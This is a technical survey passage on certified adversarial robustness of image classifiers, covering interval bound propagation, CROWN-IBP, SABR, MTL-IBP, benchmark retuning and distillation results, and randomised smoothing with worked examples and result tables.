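At the start of training, the intervals can be so wide that they carry little information. When a linear layer computes an interval's centre, positive and negative weights partly cancel, but their absolute values all add to the half-width. A common initialisation gives the weights of a layer with n inputs a variance of 2/n. With 512 inputs, such a layer multiplies the half-width by about 25, and a ReLU only halves an interval centred on zero.

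Gowal and colleagues therefore begin with ε = 0, where the worst-case scores equal the ordinary scores, and slowly raise it to the target. Their tests without this schedule showed that it was necessary. The final training radius can exceed the test radius, and their best MNIST network for radius 0.1 trained at 0.2. They also combine two losses,

κ·(clean loss) + (1 − κ)·(worst-case loss),

and lower κ from 1 to ½ during training.

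Later work largely dropped the gradual shift in κ. Kaulen and colleagues found that restoring it, with more training on the clean loss, was important for good results. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, retuning raised the clean accuracy of CROWN-IBP, a variant with tighter bounds, by nearly six percentage points over the best published results. Kaulen and colleagues chose these settings on the test set, as earlier studies had done. Choosing them on separate data gave lower scores, so the published figures are probably too high.

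In 2021, Shi and colleagues shortened the schedule with three changes that later IBP methods adopted (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025, *CTBENCH*). They scaled the initial weights to stop the intervals from growing rapidly with depth, added a penalty to control which ReLUs are active, and placed batch normalisation before every ReLU. Batch normalisation rescales each unit by its mean and spread over the current batch. The mean and spread are usually measured on clean inputs and reused for the bounds.

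Mao and colleagues found that some published programs changed these values within a single training step, so the clean loss and the robust loss were computed on slightly different networks. Their own program sets the values once per batch.

### Cost and early results

Gowal and colleagues measured training time per epoch on a small MNIST network. Ordinary training took 1.5 seconds, IBP took 3.5, adversarial training with seven PGD steps took 8.5, and an earlier certified method by Wong and colleagues took two minutes.

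After training, Gowal and colleagues compared the certified accuracy from IBP alone with the result from an exact solver, which had a time limit for each image:

| Test | IBP alone | Exact solver |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 97.08% | 97.77% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 91.79% | 91.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 44.12% | 50.02% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 31.56% | 32.04% |

Interval bounds are usually very loose on ordinary networks, so the close agreement in three of the four rows shows how far training had adapted the weights to the bound. On ImageNet images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, IBP reached a certified accuracy of 6.13% at radius 1/255. Its clean accuracy was 15.96%, compared with 51.16% for ordinary training.

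### Linear relaxations and CROWN-IBP

Earlier certified methods used tighter bounds. Raghunathan and colleagues trained with a semidefinite relaxation, which replaces the exact worst-case problem with an easier one over matrices. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) notes that semidefinite methods remain limited to smaller networks. Wong and Kolter instead used a linear program. They worked with its dual, a companion problem for which any valid solution gives a sound bound, so they did not have to solve the program exactly during training.

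Linear relaxations differ in how they treat an unstable ReLU, one whose input interval [l, u] contains both positive and negative values. The upper bound is the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). For the lower bound, DeepZ, which is equivalent to Wong and Kolter's relaxation, uses a parallel line through the origin. CROWN, also known as DeepPoly, uses either zero or the input itself, whichever leaves the smaller area between the bounds.

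These lines record how each unit depends on the network's input, so changes that cancel in the network can also cancel in the bound. At A, both ReLUs stay active for every radius below 0.5, and CROWN certifies the full true distance. At B, CROWN certifies 5/6 ≈ 0.83, while IBP certifies 0.75.

CROWN traces the bounds for every layer back to the input, so its computation grows with the square of the depth. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues introduced CROWN-IBP, which uses IBP for the hidden layers and CROWN only for the output, so its computation grows linearly with depth. The original training method gradually moves from the CROWN-IBP bound to plain IBP. Xu and colleagues later bounded the loss directly instead of each difference between class scores, which reduced the computation by a factor equal to the number of classes.

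### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

Jovanović and colleagues trained the same convolutional network on MNIST with each of five bounds and certified each version at radius 0.3 with the bound used in training. They measured each bound's tightness on an ordinarily trained network, as the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. In the table, hBox handles linear layers exactly but uses intervals for unstable ReLUs, and CROWN-IBP is the version that does not switch to plain IBP.

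| Training bound | Tightness | Loss free of jumps | Low sensitivity | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | yes | yes | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | no | yes | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | no | no | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | yes | no | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | no | no | 70.2% |

No tighter bound consistently beat IBP across four datasets. This is surprising because hBox, one of the tighter bounds, certifies every input that IBP certifies on the same network. If training always found the best weights, hBox would give at least as high a certified accuracy as IBP. Jovanović and colleagues therefore looked for properties of the bounds that make the best weights harder to find.

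One problem is discontinuity, where a tiny change in a weight makes the loss jump. Take y = ReLU(x + w) + 1, with x between −1 and 1. When w is zero or slightly negative, CROWN uses zero as the lower line and gets a lower bound of 1. When w is slightly positive, it uses the line x + w instead, and the bound falls to almost 0. The true minimum of y is 1 in both cases. The gradient on either side of the jump does not reflect it. Jovanović and colleagues proved that IBP and DeepZ never produce such jumps.

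DeepZ still trains poorly, which the researchers attribute to sensitivity, or how the output bound changes as the weights change. They moved the first layer's weights by an amount δ in a fixed direction and calculated the output bound as a function of δ. Under IBP, this function is piecewise linear. Under DeepZ or CROWN, it is a ratio of polynomials, whose degree has an upper limit of 60,000 in a network with two hidden layers and 100 units in every layer, though actual losses may be simpler. Functions of high degree can have many local optima where gradient descent stops.

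In *Towards Better Understanding of Training Certifiably Robust Models against Adversarial Examples*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2021) name the smoothness of the loss as the key factor besides tightness. Jovanović and colleagues object that the underlying theory assumes a Lipschitz-continuous loss, which is not the case for hBox, CROWN or CROWN-IBP.

The bounds in the table differ in several ways at once, so comparing them cannot separate these causes. A further experiment changed IBP itself. One version widened every interval before each ReLU by 2 at both ends, and certified accuracy was 73.4%. Other versions widened the intervals by amounts that jumped repeatedly between 0 and 2, which made them tighter than in the first version but discontinuous. Certified accuracy rose to 78.3% with few jumps, but was 68.0% with 100 times as many and 11.3% with 1,000 times as many, about the score for always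 predicting the same digit. Many discontinuities can therefore ruin training, but a few do less harm than a loose bound.

Jovanović and colleagues also tried to fix the tighter bounds. Removing the jumps from CROWN, for example, made its bounds much looser. None of the modified bounds produced better networks than IBP.

### Smoothing the loss

Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, kept the tight bounds and changed the training loss. They replaced L(θ) with its average over random changes to the weights,

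L_σ(θ) = E[L(θ + η)],

where η is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Unlike noise training, this method leaves the inputs alone.

They proved that the average is infinitely differentiable, provided the loss does not grow too fast. They also state that smoothing makes local minima less sharp, but their proof of this ignores the loss outside the minimum's neighbourhood. On one small network, noise with σ = 10⁻⁶ left a bad local minimum in place, 5 × 10⁻⁵ removed it, and 5 × 10⁻⁴ flattened almost the whole loss.

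The exact average is out of reach, so Balauca and colleagues tested two approximations. PGPE compares the loss at pairs of opposite weight changes and needs no gradients, but some runs took over a week on eight GPUs. RGS averages the gradients at two randomly changed sets of weights and was up to 40 times faster. They trained a network with about 5,000 parameters on MNIST and certified it at radius 0.1 with the same complete verifier in every case:

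| Training bound | No smoothing | PGPE | RGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 91.23% | 87.02% | 90.46% |
| CROWN-IBP | 88.76% | 90.23% | 90.71% |
| DeepPoly (CROWN) | 90.04% | 91.53% | 91.88% |

With smoothing, the tightest bound gave the best result. The RGS column is the fairer comparison because the PGPE runs started from adversarially trained weights. RGS averages gradients, but a gradient does not capture jumps, so averaging does not in general remove their effect. The improvement with RGS may therefore come more from escaping poor local minima than from repairing discontinuities.

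The paradox depends on the network as well as the bound. On a larger network trained on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at radius 2/255 was 45.36% with IBP, 53.16% with DeepPoly and 54.91% with DeepPoly and RGS. The tight bound gave higher accuracy than IBP even without smoothing, which added less than two percentage points. On a smaller network at the same radius, IBP had been one point ahead.

At 8/255, DeepPoly with RGS reached 25.25%, against 29.12% for IBP. Starting from the IBP-trained weights raised it to 29.25%. DeepPoly also takes too much computation for the field's standard 17-million-parameter network. Even so, at 2/255, a 1.25-million-parameter network trained with DeepPoly and RGS reached 59.34%, compared with 55.99% for the standard network trained with IBP.

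### What interval bounds can represent

The looseness of IBP does not limit which functions certifiable networks can approximate. Jovanović and colleagues cite a 2020 theorem by Baader and colleagues that, for any continuous function, some network approximates both the function and its true range, as computed by interval bounds, as closely as desired. Some network therefore has nearly the same scores as the example network and certificates close to 0.5 at A and 1 at B. The theorem doesn't show that training will find such a network, and the certified accuracy of trained networks is far below this theoretical limit.

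IBP cannot give exact bounds on every interval for any ReLU network that computes |x|. On the interval from −t to t, the exact upper bound is t, which |x| reaches at both ends. IBP adds up the bounds of separate units, so it can match this value only if each contributing unit reaches the same bound, upper or lower, at both −t and t. For small t, a ReLU meets this condition only if its input does too or if it outputs zero on the whole interval. In the first layer, wx + b reaches the same bound at both ends only if w = 0, so the network's output could not vary with x.

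The usual network for |x|, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), has an upper bound of 2t. The same argument rules out exact bounds for any function of one input with an isolated peak or valley, though a larger network can reduce the error.

### How IBP changes the weights

For a network with one hidden layer whose units all stay active in the box, the IBP margin is

clean margin − ε·Σᵢ |vᵢ|·‖wᵢ‖₁,

where wᵢ holds the weights into unit i, vᵢ is the weight from that unit to the margin, and ‖·‖₁ is the ℓ1 norm. The true worst case subtracts only ε·‖Σᵢ vᵢwᵢ‖₁. At A, these deductions are 4ε and 2ε. The input x2 affects the output through one path with weight +1 and another with weight −1. The two effects cancel in the network, but IBP counts both.

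Minimising the IBP loss therefore shrinks weights or makes the paths from an input agree in sign, and the network loses functions that rely on paths cancelling each other. Training can also narrow the intervals by switching units off, because a ReLU that stays inactive has an output interval of width zero. Mao and colleagues found that certified networks have fewer active units.

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) measures the effect with propagation tightness, the size of the best possible output box divided by the size of the IBP box. At A the ratio is 2ε/4ε = 0.5. IBP training raises tightness by an amount that depends on the size of the input box, and this strongly restricts the weights. Certified training gave better results with wider networks, but not with deeper ones. Balauca and colleagues point out that bound errors can grow exponentially with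 depth.

The restriction lowers clean accuracy a lot. In tests by Mao and colleagues, the standard CIFAR-10 network scored 91.27% on clean images with ordinary training, 67.49% with IBP at 2/255 and 48.51% with IBP at 8/255. Adversarial training at 8/255 gave 78.71%, but the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each.

IBP restricts networks more than necessary at small radii. SABR and MTL-IBP, which combine interval bounds with attacks, improve both clean and certified accuracy at 2/255. At 8/255 they improve clean accuracy but barely change certified accuracy. Balauca and colleagues suggest that larger boxes leave many more ReLUs unstable, so a network may need strong restrictions before a verifier can certify it.

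## SABR and MTL-IBP: combining attacks with bounds

Adversarial training minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss and produces networks that are hard to certify, while IBP training minimises an upper bound and reduces clean accuracy. The most successful recent methods for ordinary ReLU networks minimise a loss between these two bounds.

The two bounds can be far apart. In the ℓ∞ ball of radius 1.2 around B = (−1, 0) in the example network, an attack that starts at B stays there and gives a logistic loss of 0.31. The worst loss in the ball is 0.91, and the IBP loss is 1.95.

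### SABR: a smaller box around an attacked point

Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, introduced SABR, short for "small adversarial bounding regions". For each training input, the program takes three steps:

1. Run a PGD attack in the ball of radius ε and keep the point with the highest loss.
2. Move that point towards the input, if necessary, until a box of radius τε around it fits inside the ball. The ratio τ is between 0 and 1.
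3. Pass the smaller box through the network with IBP and compute the worst-case loss from the resulting intervals.

With τ = 1 this is ordinary IBP training, and as τ approaches 0 it becomes adversarial training.

For A = (1, 0) with ε = 0.4 and τ = 0.25, the attack moves to (0.6, 0). The small box has radius 0.1, so its centre moves back to (0.7, 0) to keep the box inside the full ball. IBP gives m a lower bound of 0 on the small box and −0.6 on the full ball, where the true minimum is 0.2. The corresponding losses are 0.69 for SABR, 1.04 for IBP and 0.60 for the true worst case.

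Small boxes help because interval errors grow faster than the box. A linear layer multiplies the radius of any box by a fixed factor, which Müller and colleagues measured at between 10 and 100 for most layers. In a ReLU layer, the factor depends on the size of the box. A small box often leaves an inactive unit inactive throughout, so the unit's output interval has no width, but a larger box may activate it. Around B, a box of radius 0.4 gives m an interval of zero width, while a box of radius 0.8 gives an interval from −1 to 0.2. Müller and colleagues proved that the average output radius of a ReLU layer grows more than proportionally with the input radius if negative inputs are more common than positive inputs of the same size, an imbalance they observed in trained networks.

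The SABR loss is not a sound upper bound, because it covers only a small box inside the ball. At B with ε = 1.2, the attack stays at B and the box has radius 0.3. Both ReLUs are inactive throughout the box, so the SABR loss is 0.31, below the true worst-case loss of 0.91.

### MTL-IBP and TAPS

Alessandro De Palma and five co-authors introduced MTL-IBP in 2024. It mixes the two losses directly:

α·L_ver + (1 − α)·L_adv.

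L_ver is the IBP loss over the full ball, L_adv is the loss at the attacked input, and α is between 0 and 1. At B, α ≈ 0.37 would make the mixture equal to the worst loss. At A with ε = 0.4, the attack already finds the worst loss, so any α above 0 makes the mixture exceed it. Researchers use a single α for all training inputs and choose it for the accuracy of the finished network, not for how closely the mixture matches the worst loss.

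MTL-IBP belongs to a family called expressive losses, which rise continuously from the attack loss to the IBP loss as α goes from 0 to 1. Two other members are CC-IBP, which mixes the margins before computing the loss, and Exp-IBP, which combines the two losses by multiplication. In tests by Kaulen and colleagues on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, MTL-IBP and CC-IBP performed about equally well, and Exp-IBP slightly worse.

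TAPS splits the network instead of the loss. It uses IBP for the first layers and then runs a PGD attack inside the resulting box for the remaining layers. IBP overestimates the possible range and the attack underestimates it, so the errors partly cancel. STAPS does the same but starts from SABR's smaller box.

At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, SABR and MTL-IBP each use a further adjustment to reduce the effect of the interval bounds. SABR shrinks the output interval of every ReLU by a constant factor, and MTL-IBP attacks over a larger radius than the test radius. L_adv may then come from a point outside the ball, so it is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound.

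### Why a verifier is still necessary

A low SABR or MTL-IBP loss does not certify that an input is robust, so a separate verifier has to check the full perturbation ball. Bounds that are quick to compute, such as IBP, are valid but often too loose to certify the input. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* reports a propagation tightness of 0.182 for a small SABR network at 2/255, meaning the IBP output box was about 5.5 times the size of the tightest possible box.

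The choice of verifier can even reverse a ranking. For the original MTL-IBP network at 2/255, incomplete verification certified 51.35% of the CIFAR-10 test images, and branch and bound certified 63.24%. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained earlier networks and checked them with CROWN alone, plain IBP came first with 53.21%, ahead of MTL-IBP with 50.09% and SABR with 46.29%. The choice matters much less at 8/255, where incomplete verification certified 34.64% for the original MTL-IBP network and branch and bound certified 35.44%.

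### CTBench: the same code for every method

Papers on certified training usually copied the scores of earlier methods instead of rerunning them, even when the verifiers and time limits differed. Mao and colleagues built CTBench, a shared code library, and retrained the main methods with the same network, verifier and tuning procedure. They also corrected the batch normalisation faults and strengthened a penalty on the absolute values of the weights until performance on training and validation data roughly matched.

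In CTBench, certified accuracy rose for most methods, and the lead of newer methods over IBP shrank. MTL-IBP's lead on MNIST at radius 0.3 fell from the published 0.52 percentage points to 0.10. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it fell from 0.47 points to 0.13. MTL-IBP kept a clear lead on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, although the lead fell from 10.4 points to 8.4.

Some of the higher scores came with lower clean accuracy. At 2/255, MTL-IBP's certified accuracy rose from 63.24% to 64.41% while its clean accuracy fell from 80.11% to 78.82%. Neither result is better on both measures, so one pair of numbers per method is not enough to determine which method is best.

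### Comparing whole Pareto fronts

Kaulen and colleagues therefore compared the Pareto fronts of IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP on three benchmarks, using CNN7, the field's standard seven-layer convolutional network. A setting is on the front if no other setting is better on one measure without being worse on the other.

For each method and benchmark, they ran 300 trials in three searches of 100. Each trial trained one network with settings chosen by Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to predict what to try next. The settings included the learning rate, the optimiser, the schedule for ε, and τ or α. During the search, quick incomplete verifiers estimated certified accuracy. A complete verifier, αβ-CROWN, then checked the networks on the resulting front, taking up to 1,000 seconds per image.

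The table gives clean and certified accuracy in per cent. The last two columns show configurations that Kaulen and colleagues selected from each front to compare with earlier results.

| Benchmark and method | Earlier paper | CTBench | Retuned, higher clean | Retuned, higher certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10, 2/255** | | | | |
| IBP | 66.84 / 52.85 | 67.49 / 55.99 | 71.40 / 55.54 | 69.18 / 55.99 |
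| CROWN-IBP | 71.52 / 53.97 | 67.60 / 57.11 | 76.78 / 59.86 | 76.33 / 60.94 |
| SABR | 79.24 / 62.84 | 77.86 / 63.61 | 81.96 / 64.11 | 80.15 / 64.44 |
| MTL-IBP | 80.11 / 63.24 | 78.82 / 64.41 | 79.95 / 63.99 | 79.87 / 64.54 |
| **CIFAR-10, 8/255** | | | | |
| IBP | 48.94 / 34.97 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 52.59 / 35.09 | 50.98 / 35.35 |
| CROWN-IBP | 46.29 / 33.38 | 48.25 / 32.59 | 55.11 / 33.77 | 52.47 / 34.41 |
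| SABR | 52.38 / 35.13 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 56.06 / 34.26 | 54.93 / 34.96 |
| MTL-IBP | 53.35 / 35.44 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 55.29 / 34.49 | 54.18 / 35.27 |
| **Tiny ImageNet, 1/255** | | | | |
| IBP | 25.92 / 17.87 | 26.77 / 19.82 | 34.24 / 20.79 | 32.12 / 21.60 |
| CROWN-IBP | 25.62 / 17.93 | 28.44 / 22.14 | 32.38 / 20.71 | 30.82 / 22.20 |
| SABR | 28.85 / 20.46 | 30.58 / 20.96 | 42.10 / 27.42 | 40.61 / 28.86 |
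| MTL-IBP | 37.56 / 26.09 | 35.97 / 27.73 | 39.80 / 30.45 | 39.75 / 30.67 |

At the two smaller radii, only SABR and MTL-IBP have points on the combined front. SABR tends to give higher clean accuracy and MTL-IBP higher certified accuracy. The difference is clear on Tiny ImageNet, but on CIFAR-10 MTL-IBP's certified accuracy is only 0.1 percentage points higher, which is less than the variation between training runs.

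At 8/255, all four methods contribute to the front, and progress has been slow. The best certified accuracy in the table is 35.44%, only 0.47 points above that of the 2021 version of IBP. Kaulen and colleagues describe IBP and CROWN-IBP as the strongest choices at high clean accuracy, but among the retuned networks in the table, SABR has the highest clean accuracy and IBP the lowest. IBP has the highest certified accuracy of these networks. Since the table leaves out much of each front, it is safer to conclude that the methods are close at this radius.

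### Tuning on the test set

Kaulen and colleagues tuned on the test images to match earlier studies, a practice they call "clearly problematic". They repeated the CIFAR-10 searches using a fifth of the training images as a validation set. At 2/255, every new front was worse than the corresponding original throughout, and at 8/255 almost all were. Part of the drop may come from training on fewer images.

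Each configuration was trained only once during the search, so chance also affected the fronts. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained the selected configurations with three random seeds, some no longer belonged on the front. The standard deviation between seeds was at most 0.5 points, and they disregard differences from earlier results of that size or smaller.

Within each front, the quick verifiers' rankings of the networks had an average correlation of 0.76 with the complete verifier's rankings, but the correlation was only 0.33 for MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The search may therefore have missed better MTL-IBP settings on that benchmark, where complete verification matters most.

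### The hours spent on verification

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, verifying the ten selected MTL-IBP networks took 1,311 hours, or about 131 hours each, and verifying the eleven selected SABR networks took 1,585 hours, or about 144 hours each. An IBP network took about 21 hours to verify. Finding the settings took less time than verification, at 237 hours for MTL-IBP and 227 for SABR.

Reducing the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image cut the totals to 208 and 227 hours and left the fronts largely unchanged. Kaulen and colleagues describe this as a more than tenfold reduction in total time, but by their figures it is six- to sevenfold. Longer limits still raise the certified accuracy of individual networks. The researchers recommend short limits for choosing settings and want future training methods to aim for networks that take little compute to verify.

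### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

Two methods from 2026 use distillation to try to give certified networks some of the higher clean accuracy of adversarially trained ones. In distillation, a "student" network learns to match the outputs or internal values of a "teacher", which in both methods is an adversarially trained network with the same architecture.

*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) adds a distillation term to CC-IBP to make CC-Dist. The term compares the student's features, which are the inputs to its last layer, with the teacher's features on the clean image. For each feature, CC-Dist mixes each end of the student's IBP interval with the student's value at the attacked image, using the same α as in the main loss. It then penalises the larger of the two squared distances to the teacher's value.

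AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, changes only the attack half of the MTL-IBP loss:

α·L_ver + (1 − α)·KL(teacher on the clean image, student on the attacked image).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of class probabilities differ. The usual attack loss keeps falling as the student's margin grows, however large the margin already is. The KL term is lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's, so it does not keep falling as the margin grows.

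The table again gives clean and certified accuracy in per cent. The first two columns are averages over six runs by De Palma, and the last comes from Melis and colleagues.

| Benchmark | CC-IBP | CC-Dist | AD-CERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.83 / 63.51 | 81.59 / 64.43 | 79.21 / 65.08 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.13 / 34.89 | 55.18 / 35.05 | 53.69 / 35.84 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 41.31 / 26.45 | 43.86 / 27.61 | 40.06 / 28.19 |
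| ImageNet at 64 × 64, 1/255 | 26.41 / 13.56 | 28.62 / 14.12 | not reported |

CC-Dist improved clean accuracy on every benchmark, but its gain in certified accuracy at 8/255 is within the margin of error. The students did not get their certifiability from the teachers. The verifier certified 64.4% of the first 500 CIFAR-10 test images at 2/255 for one student and 1.2% for its teacher.

Melis and colleagues also trained both distillation methods, AD-CERT and CC-Dist, with the same teacher and code. At 2/255, AD-CERT's certified accuracy was 65.20% and CC-Dist's was 59.80%. However, CC-Dist ran with the settings chosen for AD-CERT and scored almost five points below its published result. They accept that further tuning could narrow the gap.

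Better tuning without a teacher produces gains of similar size. On Tiny ImageNet, the retuned SABR network beats AD-CERT on both measures, with 40.61% clean and 28.86% certified accuracy, though its settings were chosen on the test set. At 8/255, no ReLU network in these comparisons comes close to SortNet, a network designed to have an ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant of 1. Melis and colleagues list SortNet at 54.84% clean and 40.39% certified accuracy. It loses this advantage at 2/255, where its certified accuracy is 56.94%.

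### Does certified training help against attacks?

Certified training usually gives lower accuracy under attack than good adversarial training. In CTBench's tests on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, adversarial training with PGD kept 72.41% accuracy under attack, MTL-IBP 67.69% and IBP 56.10%.

At 8/255, Mao and colleagues measured 36.02% for MTL-IBP and 35.93% for PGD training, but that PGD result is low for this network. The adversarially trained teachers in the two distillation studies reached 41.62% and 41.99%, and EDAC, a stronger form of adversarial training, reached 42.48% in CTBench.

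Certified training is more useful for fixing one-step adversarial training, which is faster than training with PGD but can cause catastrophic overfitting. De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024), in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, found that networks trained with more attack steps also had lower IBP losses, even though their training did not use IBP. This suggested that reducing the IBP loss directly might prevent the overfitting.

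When Exp-IBP was tuned for accuracy under attack instead of certified accuracy, it prevented catastrophic overfitting in common one-step training set-ups. In a few of these, it matched or exceeded adversarial training with five PGD steps. Its relative performance improved with shallower networks and longer training. Under those conditions, plain IBP outperformed ten-step PGD training at large radii on CIFAR-10.

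Exp-IBP needs interval bounds as well as attacks, which lengthens training. De Palma and colleagues therefore designed ForwAbs, a penalty that replaces the IBP loss and takes only one extra evaluation of the network. It also prevented catastrophic overfitting and made one-step training more robust, with much less added computation than Exp-IBP.

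## Randomised smoothing: a guarantee from averaging over noise

Randomised smoothing works without restricting the network, unlike Lipschitz constraints and certified training, which restrict it so that a guarantee can be proved layer by layer. Smoothing builds a second classifier, which runs the network on many noisy copies of an input and returns the most frequent answer. Two earlier groups had proved guarantees for this procedure, one using differential privacy and the other information theory. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) derived the largest radius around an input within which the class frequencies alone can guarantee that the answer stays the same.

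### The smoothed classifier and its radius

The trained network f is the base classifier. At an input x, the smoothed classifier g returns the class c with the highest probability

P(f(x + ξ) = c),

where every coordinate of ξ is independent Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Let pA be the probability of the most likely class and pB that of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that g gives the same prediction at every input whose ℓ2 distance from x is less than

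R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)),

where Φ⁻¹ is again the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With two classes, pB = 1 − pA and the radius is σΦ⁻¹(pA).

The theorem holds for any base classifier, whatever its architecture or training. It remains true if a lower bound replaces pA and an upper bound replaces pB. The guarantee applies only to g, and f may still change its answer within the certified radius, so anyone who deploys f without the averaging has no certificate.

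### Why the worst base classifier is a half-space

The proof of the theorem considers a fixed change δ to the input and all base classifiers that return class A with probability pA when noise is added to x. It depends on finding the one that returns A least often when noise is added to x + δ.

The noisy copies of x and of x + δ form two Gaussian clouds of the same width. At a point z, the density of the second cloud divided by that of the first is

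exp[(δ·(z − x) − ‖δ‖²/2)/σ²],

which increases as z moves in the direction of δ. The worst classifier returns A where this ratio is lowest, because those points count fully towards pA but contribute little around x + δ. They form a half-space:

δ·(z − x) ≤ σ‖δ‖Φ⁻¹(pA).

Any other region with the same pA replaces some of these points with points beyond the edge, which leaves the probability in the first cloud unchanged and raises it in the second. Statisticians call this argument the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

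Moving the centre by δ brings it ‖δ‖/σ standard deviations closer to the edge. Class A therefore keeps a probability of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ). By the same argument, the runner-up's probability is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖/σ). The first bound is larger than the second exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than R.

For any longer δ, there is a base classifier made of such half-spaces that has the same pA and pB at x but changes the smoothed prediction at x + δ, so pA and pB alone cannot guarantee a larger radius. If f is a linear two-class classifier, g is identical to f and R is the exact distance to the boundary. The formula for R is then the same one that Ford and colleagues used to relate errors in noise to distance.

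A second, later proof connects smoothing to Lipschitz constraints. For each class, Φ⁻¹ of its probability under noise changes by at most 1/σ times the ℓ2 change in the input. With these values as scores, the margin certificate is the margin divided by 2/σ, which equals R.

### The example network with σ = 0.5

The example network is simple enough that its probabilities can be computed exactly. Its boundary is at x1 = min(½, 1 − |x2|), with the negative class on the left. If the noise moves x2 from 0 to Z/2, where Z is a standard normal variable, the boundary is max(1, |Z|) standard deviations to the left of A = (1, 0). Averaging Φ(max(1, |Z|)) over Z gives pA = 0.8665, so the certified radius is 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.8665) ≈ 0.5 × 1.110 = 0.555.

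This certified radius exceeds the base network's true distance of 0.5 because smoothing moves the boundary. On the x1 axis, the boundary moves from 0.5 to about 0.42. The point (0.45, 0) lies inside the certified ball around A. The base network has m = −0.1 there and gives the negative class, while the smoothed classifier still gives the positive one. The smoothed boundary is 0.58 from A, only slightly more than the certified radius.

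At B = (−1, 0), the negative class has probability 0.9946. The certified radius is about 1.28, and the smoothed boundary is about 1.4 away. The global Lipschitz constant gave a certified radius of only 0.5 at B.

### Certification by sampling

For a large network, nobody can compute pA exactly. Cohen and colleagues estimate it in four steps:

1. Run the network on a small number of noisy copies, such as 100, and take the most frequent class as the candidate.
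2. Draw a new, much larger sample of n copies and count how often the network returns the candidate.
3. From that count, compute a lower bound on the candidate's probability that holds with confidence 1 − α.
4. If the bound is above ½, return the candidate and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise, abstain.

The second sample has to be new because the winning class's count in the first sample tends to overstate its probability. Step 4 assigns all the remaining probability to one runner-up. This weakens the guarantee only slightly in practice, since Cohen and colleagues observed that most of the remaining probability usually goes to a single class.

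The table shows the procedure's results for the example network with σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001, assuming that the counts match the true probabilities as closely as whole numbers allow.

| Noisy copies | Radius at A | Radius at B | Radius if every copy agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.48 | 1.07 | 1.23 |
| 100,000 | 0.55 | 1.25 | 1.91 |
| Exact probabilities | 0.555 | 1.28 | unlimited |

At B, for instance, 995 of 1,000 copies fall in the negative class. The lower bound on that class's probability is then 0.984, and the radius is 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.984) ≈ 1.07. With 1,000 copies, the method abstains, giving no certificate, if fewer than 550 fall in the candidate class.

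The last column shows how the sample size caps the radius. Even if all n copies agree, the lower bound is only α^(1/n), so the radius cannot exceed

σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

The cap is 2.46σ for 1,000 copies and 3.81σ for 100,000, so a hundred times as much computation raises it by 55%. A cap of 4σ takes about 218,000 copies.

### What the probability of error covers

With α = 0.001, the procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a wrong certificate for a given input. That chance comes from using randomly sampled noisy copies of the input, so a stronger attack doesn't change it. Over a test set of 10,000 images, the expected number of wrong certificates is at most ten.

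Cohen and colleagues therefore call their results "approximate" certified accuracy and derive a correction. For a result of 49% on 500 images, the correction gives a lower bound of 48.0% with 99.9% confidence. The choice of images adds more uncertainty than this, because 49% measured on 500 random images has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points.

Predicting with the smoothed classifier also requires sampling noisy copies of the input. The prediction procedure returns the most frequent class if it leads the second by a statistically significant amount, and otherwise abstains. The probability that it returns a class other than g(x) is at most α. With 100 noisy copies of each ImageNet image and σ = 0.25, a prediction took 0.15 seconds and the procedure abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%.

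An attacker can exploit the abstentions. Near the edge of the certified ball, the top two classes may be almost equally likely, and the procedure then often abstains. The certificate guarantees that g's prediction won't change within the ball, but not that a finite sample will be large enough to identify that prediction.

### The 2019 ImageNet results and the choice of σ

At the time, smoothing was the only certified method that worked on full-resolution ImageNet. Cohen and colleagues trained a separate ResNet-50 for each value of σ, adding noise of that strength to the training images. They certified 500 test images with 100,000 noisy copies each, which took 110 seconds per image.

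| σ | Clean accuracy | Certified at ℓ2 radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 19% | 12% |

The zeros follow from the sampling cap, which limits the certified radius to 0.95 for σ = 0.25 and 1.91 for σ = 0.50. A summary table in the paper lists the 19% at radius 2 under σ = 0.50, but this is impossible because radius 2 exceeds the cap. The detailed results list it under σ = 1.00.

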